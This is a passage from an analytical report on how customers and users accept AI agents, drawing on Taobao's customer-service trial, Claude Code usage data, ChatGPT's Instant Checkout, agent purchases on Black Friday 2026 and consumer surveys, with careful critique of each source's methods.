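| Repeat contact within a week | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Rating out of 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |

This is strong evidence about the agent as it was in August 2024. The software labelled chats as suitable or unsuitable in both groups and assigned them without regard to a worker's performance, so the trial compared similar customers with similar problems. The average chat lasted just under eight minutes, so the agent probably saved a little over a minute per suitable chat. Ratings fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

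Customers with other problems gained slightly. Workers who had the agent switched away from these chats a little less often, and customers rated them 0.091 points higher. There were about 16 times as many of these chats, so Taobao's overall average rating did not fall. That average alone would not show a company that customers who got the agent were less happy. If both effects stayed the same size, the average would start to fall once more than about 18% of chats went to the agent.

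### Were the problems solved?

The researchers conclude that the agent made customers less satisfied but made little difference to whether their problems were solved. The evidence for the first conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

The researchers treated a problem as unsolved if the customer contacted Taobao about it again within seven days. This happened after 43% of all chats, so human staff often failed to solve problems too. In suitable chats, the agent increased repeat contacts by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 5.2). With hourly instead of daily averages, the estimated increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The agent probably caused a few extra repeat contacts.

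Counting repeat contacts also misses some failures. Customers who give up on a refund or believe a wrong answer don't come back. If the customer who was 55 short had accepted the agent's reply, Taobao would have recorded a quick chat with no repeat contact.

The ratings have a different weakness because customers rated only 17% of chats. This share was similar for both groups of workers, but suitable chats were such a small part of their work that a change in how often customers rated them would barely have affected the overall share. If unhappy customers were especially likely to rate the agent, the true fall was smaller than 0.412, though this tendency would have to be strong to explain the whole fall.

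### Four ways a chat could go

The researchers then divided the agent's chats according to whether a person took over and why. They compared each kind with similar chats that workers without the agent had handled from the start:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
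| A monitor detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| A worker took over before either monitor reacted | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) | −0.524 |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | −0.858 |

The published figures overstate the reductions in duration, because the researchers measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the results as percentages. The discrepancy is greater for larger changes. They report that chats the agent finished alone were 64.6% faster, which works out at about 48% less time. The 16.8% reduction in the main result becomes 15.5%.

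These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the trial did not randomise which customers became frustrated. The researchers matched each of the agent's chats with a human worker's chat on 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's record. But two customers can open with the same polite sentence about a failed payment even though one has a much harder problem. The harder problem is more likely to end in frustration with the agent, while the matched human chat may have involved an easy one. Part of the fall of 0.928 may therefore reflect difficult problems that would have gone badly with anyone.

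Frustrated customers also seem to have been more likely to leave ratings. Customers rated 23% of all chats in that comparison, including both the agent's chats and their human matches, and 15% to 17% in the other three. If customers rated 17% of the human matches, in line with the other comparisons, about 30% of the frustrated customers left a rating. Those who didn't may have been less angry.

The bias is probably in the opposite direction for chats that the agent finished alone. These chats should include many of the easiest problems, since neither the monitors nor the worker stepped in. Yet customers rated them 0.858 points lower than similar chats with a person.

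Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, told Kardashian that the key finding was the failure to win back frustrated customers, but they made up fewer than one in eleven of the agent's customers. Multiplying each fall in rating by its share of chats gives an average fall of 0.45, close to the main result. About two thirds of that fall comes from chats that the agent finished alone, so winning back every frustrated customer would still have left most of it.

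### When a person should take over

Customers whose problems the agent could not solve rated their chats as highly as customers who had a person throughout, although their chats took longer. This is a little surprising, because Kagan and colleagues found gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to try a bot that may pass the customer on. But the handover at Taobao was better than most, because the supervising worker took over the same chat. The customer did not have to phone another number, and the worker could presumably read what had already happened. Some customers may not have noticed the change.

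The handover also came early. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that these customers had about three exchanges with the agent before a person took over, compared with three to four when workers stepped in unprompted. Frustrated customers had about seven before the monitor reacted.

Workers who took over late also sent slightly fewer messages, 8.9 on average compared with at least 9.9 in the other escalated chats. When a language model scored the messages, these workers were rated less active in asking questions and offering solutions, but no different in empathy. The researchers suggest learned helplessness as an explanation, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will help.

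That may explain part of the 0.928-point fall, but it could hardly explain most of it. The gap is only about one message in ten, and a worker who joins after seven exchanges may have fewer questions left to ask. The time the customer had already wasted seems at least as good an explanation.

The evidence that early takeover causes better ratings is suggestive at best. Workers chose which chats to enter, and they may have picked the ones they thought they could save. Taobao could test this by making the frustration monitor more sensitive in a random half of chats and comparing the ratings of all customers in each half.

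A more sensitive monitor would interrupt some chats that were going well, which would take up staff time. The researchers also discuss having specialists do the supervision, since they might notice trouble sooner. Lu points out that these specialists would deal with angry customers all the time, and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition. The workers in the trial did both jobs, and the small improvement in their other chats might disappear if the company split the roles.

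None of the four categories covers customers who ask for a person. A button for this would let customers decide when to switch, without relying on software to recognise anger in their messages. It would also give the company a better measure of how many people accept the agent.

### AI that writes for the staff

The Taobao researchers suspect that ratings fell because the agent communicated differently from human workers. Two trials of AI that drafts messages for staff suggest that AI-written text does not have to annoy customers.

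*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on another randomised trial at Alibaba. The company randomly gave some service workers an assistant that wrote ready-made messages diagnosing the customer's problem and proposing a solution. Workers could send the messages, change them or ignore them. Kardashian describes this kind of assistant as the state of the art in early 2024. Service became faster and ratings rose, while repeat contacts did not change significantly.

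At the same company, ratings rose when AI drafted messages for a worker and fell when AI dealt with customers directly. The two trials were separate and used different software, and they probably covered different problems. Still, an important difference is that a worker could stop a bad draft before the customer saw it. A careful worker would not have told the customer with the incomplete refund that there was no issue.

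The weakest workers improved the most with the assistant, but the best ones received lower ratings and had more repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues found that top performers who used it spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly. Workers who already write good answers gain little from a draft and still have to read it.

In the other, older trial, Zhang and Narayandas studied 138 workers at a company that sells prepared meals by weekly subscription. The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* date the data to between December 2020 and November 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The company gave workers access to suggested replies on different dates until all had it, and the researchers compared 256,934 conversations with and without access. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that workers with the suggestions replied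 22% faster and that their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions.

Customers' last messages were also more positive. This measure is cruder than a rating, because many customers end a chat with "Thank you" even when they aren't satisfied. Still, the result suggests that the AI's help didn't put people off.

The benefit depended on whether the worker could do anything about the problem. When customers wanted to cancel, the AI sometimes found a reason the company could address. In one case it told the worker that a customer was leaving because of dietary restrictions, and suggested a plan with low-fat meals. Customers with repeat complaints also got faster and more informative replies, but their mood barely improved. One kept receiving the wrong deliveries because of problems at a new warehouse. The company offered credit, and the customer replied that this was "not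 a solution".

The cancellations raise a doubt about the measure. A customer who came to cancel and left with a different subscription may have found a better product or just met a more skilful salesperson, and their last message could be cheerful in either case.

### Who customers think they are talking to

The Taobao researchers don't report whether the company told customers that an AI was answering, but some customers evidently suspected it. The researchers list doubts about "the identity or competence of the service provider" among the ways a chat could fail, and the frustration monitor checked for scepticism as well as anger. In the refund chat, the agent and the worker both address the customer as "dear", so the greeting would not have revealed which one was the AI.

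Customers could have given lower ratings simply because they suspected they were talking to a bot. In the experiments by Castelo and colleagues, some participants were told that their chatbot was human, and the University of Alberta reported that what participants believed about this affected their satisfaction. A much faster bot that answered every question overcame the bias against bots. Taobao's agent was also much faster when it completed a chat without human help, but it relied on templates and may not have answered every question. To separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of the answers, Taobao would have to vary what it tells customers about who is answering, as well as who answers.

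Companies have a strong reason not to tell customers that a seller is a chatbot. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, tested the effects of this disclosure in a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers. According to a press release reprinted in Power Systems Design's *Artificial Intelligence can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), undisclosed bots were four times as effective at selling as inexperienced workers. Customers who knew about the bot were curt and bought less, because they thought it knew less and had less empathy.

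That was long before most people had talked to a capable AI, so the effect may well be smaller now. But the conflict of interest remains, because a company that hides its bot can get customers to use it without their having really accepted it. Those customers also can't adjust their trust to suit a bot. For example, a customer who is told there is no issue with her refund might not check her bank statement if she thinks a member of staff has looked into it, though she might if she knew the answer came from a bot.

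Customers can also mistake a person for a bot. At the meal company, some customers reached a person after a bot had failed to help them. When that person used AI suggestions to reply very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Their mood was better when replies were slower. However, the company randomised access to the suggestions, not the delay, so some of the slower replies may have been better for other reasons, such as more careful reading.

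Workers also used slightly fewer of the AI's suggestions after the bot had failed to understand a customer. Zhang and Narayandas could not tell whether the workers had lost confidence in the AI or wanted to spare the customer more AI. They suggest that companies could delay the suggestions in these cases, or explain to customers that a person is answering and that AI only makes suggestions. Explaining this is more honest and doesn't make anyone wait.

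### A bot or no answer at all

Whether customers are better off with a bot depends on what they would get without it. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven trials that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The biggest gain, a 16.3% rise in sales, came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, in any language and at any hour.

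The trial included 44,614 customers who asked for help in September and October 2023. Two thirds of them got the chatbot. The others got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available, the platform's normal practice for such questions. The result shows that this chatbot increased sales compared with that message. It doesn't show how the chatbot would have compared with a person, so the findings from Taobao, where customers could reach a person, don't contradict it.

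Higher sales don't necessarily mean better service. Fang and colleagues say the bot may have informed customers or persuaded them, and their data can't separate the two. The platform did not share the conversations, so nobody outside it could check whether the bot's answers were true. Across the trials, returns did not increase and customers' ratings did not fall, which is some evidence that the AI did not mislead many buyers. Less experienced customers increased their spending the most. They probably had the most to learn from a helpful answer, but they may also have been the easiest to persuade. Two of the researchers had worked as consultants for the platform, and a third had been an employee.

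Another trial tested live AI translation for staff in the Philippines, who answered customers in English. Around 200,000 customers who did not speak English took part in October 2023. The translation raised their reported satisfaction by 5.2%, according to the platform's own analysis. Like the chatbot, it gave customers something they had lacked, and it left a person in charge of the answer.

In a third trial, an AI agent helped to contest chargebacks, which are customers' requests to reverse a payment. Sellers on the platform had left more than half of these disputes unanswered. From October to December 2023, the agent worked in place of a handful of outsourced workers, who had handled most cases with general templates. The success rate of the defence rose by 15%, again according to the platform's own analysis.

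Some chargebacks are fraudulent, and honest sellers deserve a proper defence. But a customer with a good claim now faces a better-prepared seller, which may make it harder for her to get her money back. She has no reason to rate the agent or even know about it, so a trial that measured only customer satisfaction would miss this effect.

### What a better agent might change

None of these trials tested a model from 2026, and Taobao's AI customer service has changed since its trial. Caixin Global (2025) reports that it handled 300 million interactions during the 2025 Double 11 sale and resolved a significant portion of them without human help.

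A more capable agent should need a person to take over less often, but this would not necessarily make customers happier. In August 2024, problems beyond the agent's abilities did not measurably lower ratings, because a person took over. Most of the fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone. If a newer agent also finished all the chats that were beyond the 2024 agent's abilities, and customers liked them no better than the ones finished by the agent in 2024, the average fall in ratings would grow from 0.45 to about 0.82.

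That assumption is pessimistic because the 2024 agent worked from templates, and newer ones can write more natural replies and handle less standard problems. A new trial at Taobao could show whether customers still give lower ratings to chats that an agent finishes alone. Researchers should tell a random half of the customers that they are talking to an AI, and check whether refunds arrived instead of relying on repeat contacts.

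A trial should also let some customers choose. *When AI Decides*, by Wu, Fang and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly a million customers that comes closer to this. Some customers receive an AI-generated offer to keep the product and take a partial refund, while the others have to return it for a full refund. Accepting the offer is a real decision about money, but it depends on how much customers dislike posting parcels as well as on what they think of the AI.

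## Usage records: what people actually hand over

Taobao's customers could not choose whether an AI agent answered them. People who use coding and shopping agents have mostly chosen to, or their employers have chosen for them, and the users decide how much to let the agent do. Records of this use are therefore the most direct evidence of acceptance. But the companies that sell the agents or process their payments hold nearly all of these records and choose which figures to publish.

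### More auto-approval and more interruptions

The most detailed figures are about Claude Code and come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

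People who let an agent run freely also stop it more often, perhaps because they have no approval prompt at which to refuse an action. If Claude is about to edit the wrong file, a new user sees a prompt and refuses, while an experienced user on auto-approve sees the edit happening and stops it. Both catch the same mistake, but presumably only the experienced user's response counts as an interruption.

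The switch to auto-approve probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of turns and interruptions depended only on the setting, a rise from 5% to 9% would require users to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others, which is a very large difference. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also know better when to step in, and may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

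Users sometimes interrupt Claude when it has done nothing wrong. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help to carry on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%).

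Anthropic concludes that experienced users still monitor the agent in some way. That is fair for the 9% of turns they interrupt, but in the other 91% they may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or they may not have been watching. Interruption rates also can't show how many mistakes users missed, so they are poor evidence that users' trust in the agent is well calibrated.

### Learning, defaults and dropping out

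Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that the default settings may explain part of it. At the time, Claude Code asked new users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so even those who wanted auto-approval from the first day had to find out that it existed. Since August 2026, users on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, so new users on those plans now delegate more before they have any experience with the agent. People may also turn off the prompts because they are tired of approving actions.

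Dropout could produce the same pattern even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose 20% of new users always use auto-approve and the other 80% never do. If everyone in the first group reaches 750 sessions but only 37.5% of the second group does, auto-approvers will make up 40% of those who remain. This example is extreme, but people who find the agent unreliable or the prompts tiresome are plausibly more likely to give up on it.

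The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Their habits may be a poor guide to those of a programmer who opens the agent twice a week.

Anthropic could follow the same people over time to test whether experience makes users delegate more or whether those who delegate less stop using the tool. If people who later reached 750 sessions were already using auto-approve in 40% of their first 50, experience did not make them more willing to delegate. If they started at 20%, it probably did, though the default setting could also explain the increase.

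### How long people leave an agent alone

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

Anthropic argues that models could work more independently than people let them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Another is an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

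The second reason is weak. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, and an agent may work much faster, so it could finish a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and a user who expects the agent to fail half the time has a good reason to stay nearby.

Data from Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with the higher interruption rate among experienced customers, because the staff figures count interventions per session over months in which the product improved, whereas the customer figures compare people with more and less experience.

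Staff at an AI company are not typical users, so *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, looks at OpenAI's workers separately from individual customers and organisations. The workers have no limit on how much AI they use and share a lot of advice about it, while individual customers often fit Codex into their work only to a limited extent. The gap between these two groups may have as much to do with cost and know-how as with trust.

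Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. This may be partly because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. Experienced users may also be more likely to take on complex work. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

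### Browsing agents and personal agents

Much less is known about delegation outside programming. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies Comet, a browser with an agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that people in knowledge-intensive occupations use Comet most, and Anthropic's summary of the study says that productivity and learning tasks dominate.

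Comet's users are therefore mostly people who work at a computer and can often judge the result themselves. Many learning tasks end with something to read, so heavy use of a browsing agent doesn't necessarily mean that people let it send messages or spend money.

*How are AI agents used?* also reports that people in richer countries use Perplexity, ChatGPT and Claude more. Income and the number of office jobs seem more likely to explain this than differences in trust. Most of the research covers American platforms, so it provides very little evidence about China. There is also little evidence on how many agents in use have any tools for taking action, rather than only tools for reading and reasoning.

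There is even less evidence about the newest personal agents. Neither OpenAI nor OpenClaw's developers seem to have published a comparable breakdown of what people hand over to dots or OpenClaw. Muse does at least leave a record of its purchases.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI tried to sell products inside ChatGPT a year before Muse existed. ChatGPT could already suggest products, but users had to follow a link to the shop to buy them. Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, let them press a "Buy" button and confirm the order, shipping and payment details in the chat (Fortune, 2025). The shop still handled delivery, returns and customer support, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

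ChatGPT's Instant Checkout lasted about five months. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March 2026. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* reports that people researched and compared products in ChatGPT, then went back to familiar shopping sites to pay. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the buy button's conversion rate (the share of opportunities that ended in a purchase) at less than 1%, compared with an industry average of 3–4%. The comparison is a little unfair, because somebody asking a chatbot for ideas is usually further from buying than somebody already browsing a shop.

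This doesn't prove that people don't trust AI to buy things, because Instant Checkout involved hardly any delegation. The user chose the boots, pressed the button and confirmed the details, so if the boots were wrong, that was mostly her own mistake. She may have been reluctant to give ChatGPT her card details, but that is a different worry from letting an agent decide what to buy.

There was also not much to buy. More than a million Shopify merchants were supposed to join, according to Vaughn of the news site Forkast, but in March 2026 Shopify's president said only around a dozen were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, as reported in Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI had trouble keeping product listings up to date, and payment companies worried about fraudulent or mistaken purchases, according to EcomCrew. OpenAI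 also had no system ready to collect state sales taxes, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans*.

So few shops took part that the low number of purchases is weak evidence of what customers would have done in a working version. The habit of researching in one place and paying in another is more informative, because people could have done both in ChatGPT for at least some products.

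### Black Friday 2026

By November 2026, agents could do much more of the shopping, but they placed only about $20 million of orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Landymore compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same period in 2025. By that comparison, the agents' share was about 0.05%, or less if Stripe's total grew in 2026.

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a smaller share, about one order in 6,150. The two figures are compatible because agents' orders are larger than average. FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion* counts 578 million transactions over the 2025 weekend. One in 6,150 of those would be about 94,000 orders, so $20 million would average $213 per order. This is close to the $218 average in Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers agents' orders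 at shops that use Forter's fraud-prevention service.

So the figure of one in 6,150 is believable, but the match doesn't prove that Manic calculated it this way. If so, the figure compares agents' orders in 2026 with everybody's orders in 2025, and it is a share of Stripe's transactions rather than of all online shopping. Agents can also pay in other ways. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, noted in October that OpenAI did not yet use Stripe's wallet, Link, for purchases by agents. The share would still be tiny after any reasonable correction.

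Stripe's own announcement emphasised that spending through agents had reached 115 times its 1 September level, an annual rate of more than $1 billion, as reported in FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). If the peak was only slightly above $1 billion a year, agents were spending about $24,000 a day at the start of September. Meta launched Muse a week later. Much of the increase therefore reflects a popular new product, and it doesn't show that users of older agents had come to trust them more.

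Forter's data show a similar pattern. Muse placed 53% of agents' orders on Forter's network in the last week of November, ahead of xAI's Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. Agents were ordering 16 times as often at the end of November as in the first week of September. That multiple is much smaller than Stripe's, but such multiples mean little without the starting volumes.

Agents may also have visited far more shops than they bought from. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from AI shopping agents quadrupled in a month on commercetools, a platform that runs online shops, mainly because of personal agents. Some of these agents may have compared prices for people who then bought the goods themselves. Delegating the search but not the purchase would broadly fit the recommendations from Parasuraman and colleagues' model.

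### Do buyers come back?

People may buy through an agent once out of curiosity, so repeat purchases are better evidence of acceptance. Landymore reports that Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said consumers who use agents "seem to be coming back". According to FinWave Japan, 41% of the people who bought through agents over the Black Friday weekend were doing so for the first time, so 59% had done it before.

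This figure shows that many people have bought more than once, but not what share of buyers return. Suppose 50,000 people bought through agents that weekend, 29,500 of them for at least the second time. Those repeat buyers would be almost three quarters of everyone who had tried it before if that group numbered 40,000, but only one in ten if it numbered 300,000. To show how many return, Stripe would need to report what share of September's new buyers bought again by the end of November.

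On Black Friday, agents placed 71% more orders than on the previous Friday, and 49% more people used them. Orders per user therefore rose by about 15%. This suggests that existing users kept using their agents when the deals were best, though people generally buy more on Black Friday.

### Why so few purchases?

Distrust is the obvious reason more people don't buy through AI agents. Only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), and some banks refuse to cover losses caused by agents. But people who do buy through agents use them for more than small purchases. On Forter's network, their average order was more than twice the $98 average for direct purchases, and 28% of agents' orders since September were for over $200.

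The people who trusted agents least never placed an order, so they don't appear in the data. The buyers may also be richer than average, and some were booking travel, which averaged $509. The records suggest only that trust isn't a problem for the few people who buy through agents, and they can't show what is stopping everyone else.

Agents may also save too little time. Shopifreaks argues that half of online sales in the United States happen on Amazon and Shopify, where paying is already about as quick and easy as it could be. In the earlier worked example, instructing an agent took 3 minutes. A shopper who can reorder her usual running shoes in 2 minutes would lose time by delegating, even if the agent never made a mistake.

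The kinds of things agents bought support this explanation. In early and mid-November, flights, travel and accommodation made up more than 40% of the value of purchases through agents on Stripe. Retail became the largest category during the sales, reaching 63% on Black Friday. Comparing dates and prices for a trip can take an evening, so an agent can save much more time on travel than on a simple purchase. If fear of an expensive mistake were the main obstacle, people would be expected to start with cheap, simple purchases. A count of orders would be a better test, because one flight costs as much as several pairs of shoes and measuring by value therefore exaggerates the importance of travel.

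Some people surely like shopping. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, said that it is "not really a problem to be solved". But this doesn't explain very well what happened in ChatGPT. People who enjoy shopping should want to browse themselves and leave the tedious payment form to the machine, yet users of Instant Checkout did nearly the opposite. Perhaps asking a chatbot about products is itself a pleasant way to browse.

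A shortage of participating shops explains the failure of Instant Checkout much better than it explains the small total on Black Friday. ChatGPT can complete an order only where the shop supports its checkout system. Muse and Grok use the shop's ordinary website and don't need the shop to sign up. The share of orders on Forter's network placed by such agents rose from 15% in the second week of September to 80% in late November. Shops can still block them, and Forter advises its customers not to block shopping agents along with other bots, which suggests that some do.

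Shopping by agents was also new. Tedeschi called it "a three-month-old technology". Muse was available only in the United States, and OpenAI was still extending dots to more subscribers in December. Payment was less of an obstacle, as Link had 300 million users and worked with about 200 agents by October, according to Konrad. Many people who might have used an agent on Black Friday didn't have one, or had never thought of asking one to shop.

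Agents probably place few orders mostly because they are new and save people little. Distrust also kept an unknown number of people who had an agent from using it. The agents' share would have to grow about 60-fold to reach 1% of orders. Stripe recently saw faster growth than that, but it started from almost nothing and was helped by a major launch, so it would be unwise to assume that growth will continue at the same rate.

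The total was low even though Muse already offers some recourse. Meta could learn more about the role of distrust by running a trial that also offers a random half of its users full cover for theft through a hacked agent. If those users bought much more than the rest, fear of loss was holding them back. If they didn't, better protection would still be good for them, but it wouldn't increase sales much.

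### Why coding came first

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting calls overstates software's share of tasks, because an agent may edit and test code dozens of times in one task. If software tasks needed ten times as many calls as other tasks, they could produce half of the calls while making up only about 9% of the tasks. Still, programmers let agents work for many minutes at a time, while hardly anyone lets them buy clothes.

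The two jobs differ in ways that matter a good deal in the theory of delegation:

| | Fixing a bug | Buying boots |
|---|---|---|
| Work saved | Often hours | Often minutes |
| Checking the result | Run the program and its tests | Wait for the parcel and try them on |
| Undoing a mistake | Restore the previous version | Send them back, if the shop allows it |
| Who is involved before the mistake comes to light | Often only the programmer | The shop, the payment company and the courier |

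Users can see the value of a coding agent more easily than that of a shopping agent. When a program that crashed this morning works in the afternoon, the user knows roughly how long the repair would have taken her. To judge a shopping agent, she would have to know whether the boots it found were cheaper elsewhere, and finding out means doing the search she wanted to avoid.

Code is also easier to check. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see if it works, and compare and review it before releasing it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* likewise describes software as a field where AI's output is comparatively easy to verify. Programmers can therefore learn how reliable an agent is from many quick, easy trials, which isn't possible for someone who buys boots twice a year.

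Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change within minutes. As in the worked example, this means an agent can fail more often and still save time, so it could be worth using for code well before it was good enough for purchases. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample seemed irreversible, though that also reflects how much of the sample was software.

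These advantages have limits, because tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, and restoring old code won't bring back a deleted customer database. Programmers seem to know this, since some of those who interrupted Claude did so to test, commit or deploy the code themselves. Deploying code, which puts it into live use, is the step most like confirming a purchase.

Coding also came first for other reasons. Programmers built the first widely used agents, largely for themselves, and were used to typing commands and repairing unreliable tools. Their employers often pay for the agent and for its mistakes. Coding agents have also been available longer. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, almost a year and a half before Meta released Muse. Anthropic says it is unclear whether other fields will follow the same path, and expects trust to grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance,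 where checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort.

Travel bookings may help tell these explanations apart. A hotel booking with free cancellation is almost as easy to undo as a change to a program, while a non-refundable booking at the same hotel is not. The same person can make either booking with the same agent in about the same time. If reversibility matters as much as the theory implies, agents should book a larger share of refundable rooms than of non-refundable ones, after allowing for price. Payment companies and travel sites probably have the records needed to check this.

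## Surveys: what people say they would hand over

Unlike payment records, surveys include people who would never let an agent spend their money, but the published results vary widely. In one 2026 survey, 69% of respondents said they would let AI buy something without their approval, compared with 9% in another.

The 69% comes from Croud (2026), a marketing agency that helps brands get AI models to recommend them. The 51% comes from a survey by the payments company Adyen, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Commerce Report* (2026). *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports the 9%, from a survey by the consulting firm Accenture. Gartner (2026) found that at most 11% would let AI make a purchase decision. The table also includes results from Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* and Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial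 Services 2025 Survey* (2026), and the 23% that Wahba reported in November.

| Source | Who answered | What AI would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croud | 2,000 US consumers | Buy without approval in at least one category | 69% |
| Crowdfund Insider | US consumers | Handle the whole purchase once preferences are set | 51% |
| Wright and colleagues | 25,590 people in 16 countries | Choose within limits, with the user approving payment | 32% |
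| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada | Buy and pay alone, even with preset limits | About 25% at most |
| Consumer Reports | 4,073 US adults | Buy routine products without approval each time | About 24% |
| Wahba | Adults | Handle transactions | 23% |
| Gartner | 322 US consumers | Make the purchase decision in a given category | 11% at most |
| Wright and colleagues | The same 25,590 people | Shop and pay alone within limits | 9% |

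### How the question shapes the answer

In Croud's survey, 69% of people said they would let AI buy without approval in at least one of ten categories of purchase. No single category got more than 27%. The overall figure would have been 27% if the same people had said yes every time, and about 94% if each person's ten answers had been unrelated. Adding an eleventh category could have raised the 69% but not lowered it.

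PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa company commissioned, seems to combine answers in the same way. It reports that 61% of 5,241 people in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates would let agents make purchases if the safeguards and benefits were right. But the most popular of the 11 conditions, a 24-hour cancellation window, persuaded only 22%.

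Willingness to let AI spend money also depends on the amount. In TechWyse's *77% of US Consumers Now Use AI to Shop*, 31% would not let AI spend anything on its own. The other 69% would allow some spending, but 38% of all respondents would set the limit at $20 or $50, and only 12% would allow more than $100.

Accenture's report describes the 32% as ready to hand over purchase decisions, but under its definition the user still checks the agent's choice and approves the payment. The example is a family holiday for under $2,000, which the user promises to check. For the 9%, the example is an agent that takes over the grocery shopping on a budget of $200 a week.

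The same report opens with the finding that 74% would rather rely on their own AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. This doesn't contradict the 9%, because a person can prefer the agent to her best friend without wanting either to have her card.

Adyen and Forrester asked about similar arrangements, in which the user sets preferences or limits and the AI then buys on its own. Adyen found that 51% of respondents were willing to use one, while three quarters of Forrester's respondents were uncomfortable with the idea. Some of the difference may arise because the surveys covered different countries, and people can also be willing to do something that makes them uncomfortable.

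Survey results differ even for similar products in the same country. Croud found that 26% of US consumers would let an agent buy household essentials without approval, while Gartner found that no more than 11% would let AI decide on household supplies. Gartner's small sample has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, far too little to explain the gap. Gartner also asked about letting AI narrow down the choices, which 31% would allow for household supplies. If respondents had to pick one level of help, some who would have accepted an AI decision may have chosen this option instead.

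Examples can also change people's answers. For a 2025 survey described in *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce*, Visa showed people a video of AI helping with four kinds of shopping. In a test by Fin (2026), which sells AI agents for customer support, 49% of 1,026 respondents described a positive experience with AI, and the share rose to 74% after they saw Fin's agent solve a real customer's problem. Fin presents this as trust growing with proof, but one success that Fin picked is poor evidence of how often its agent succeeds. Showing half of the respondents a failure would have been a fairer test.

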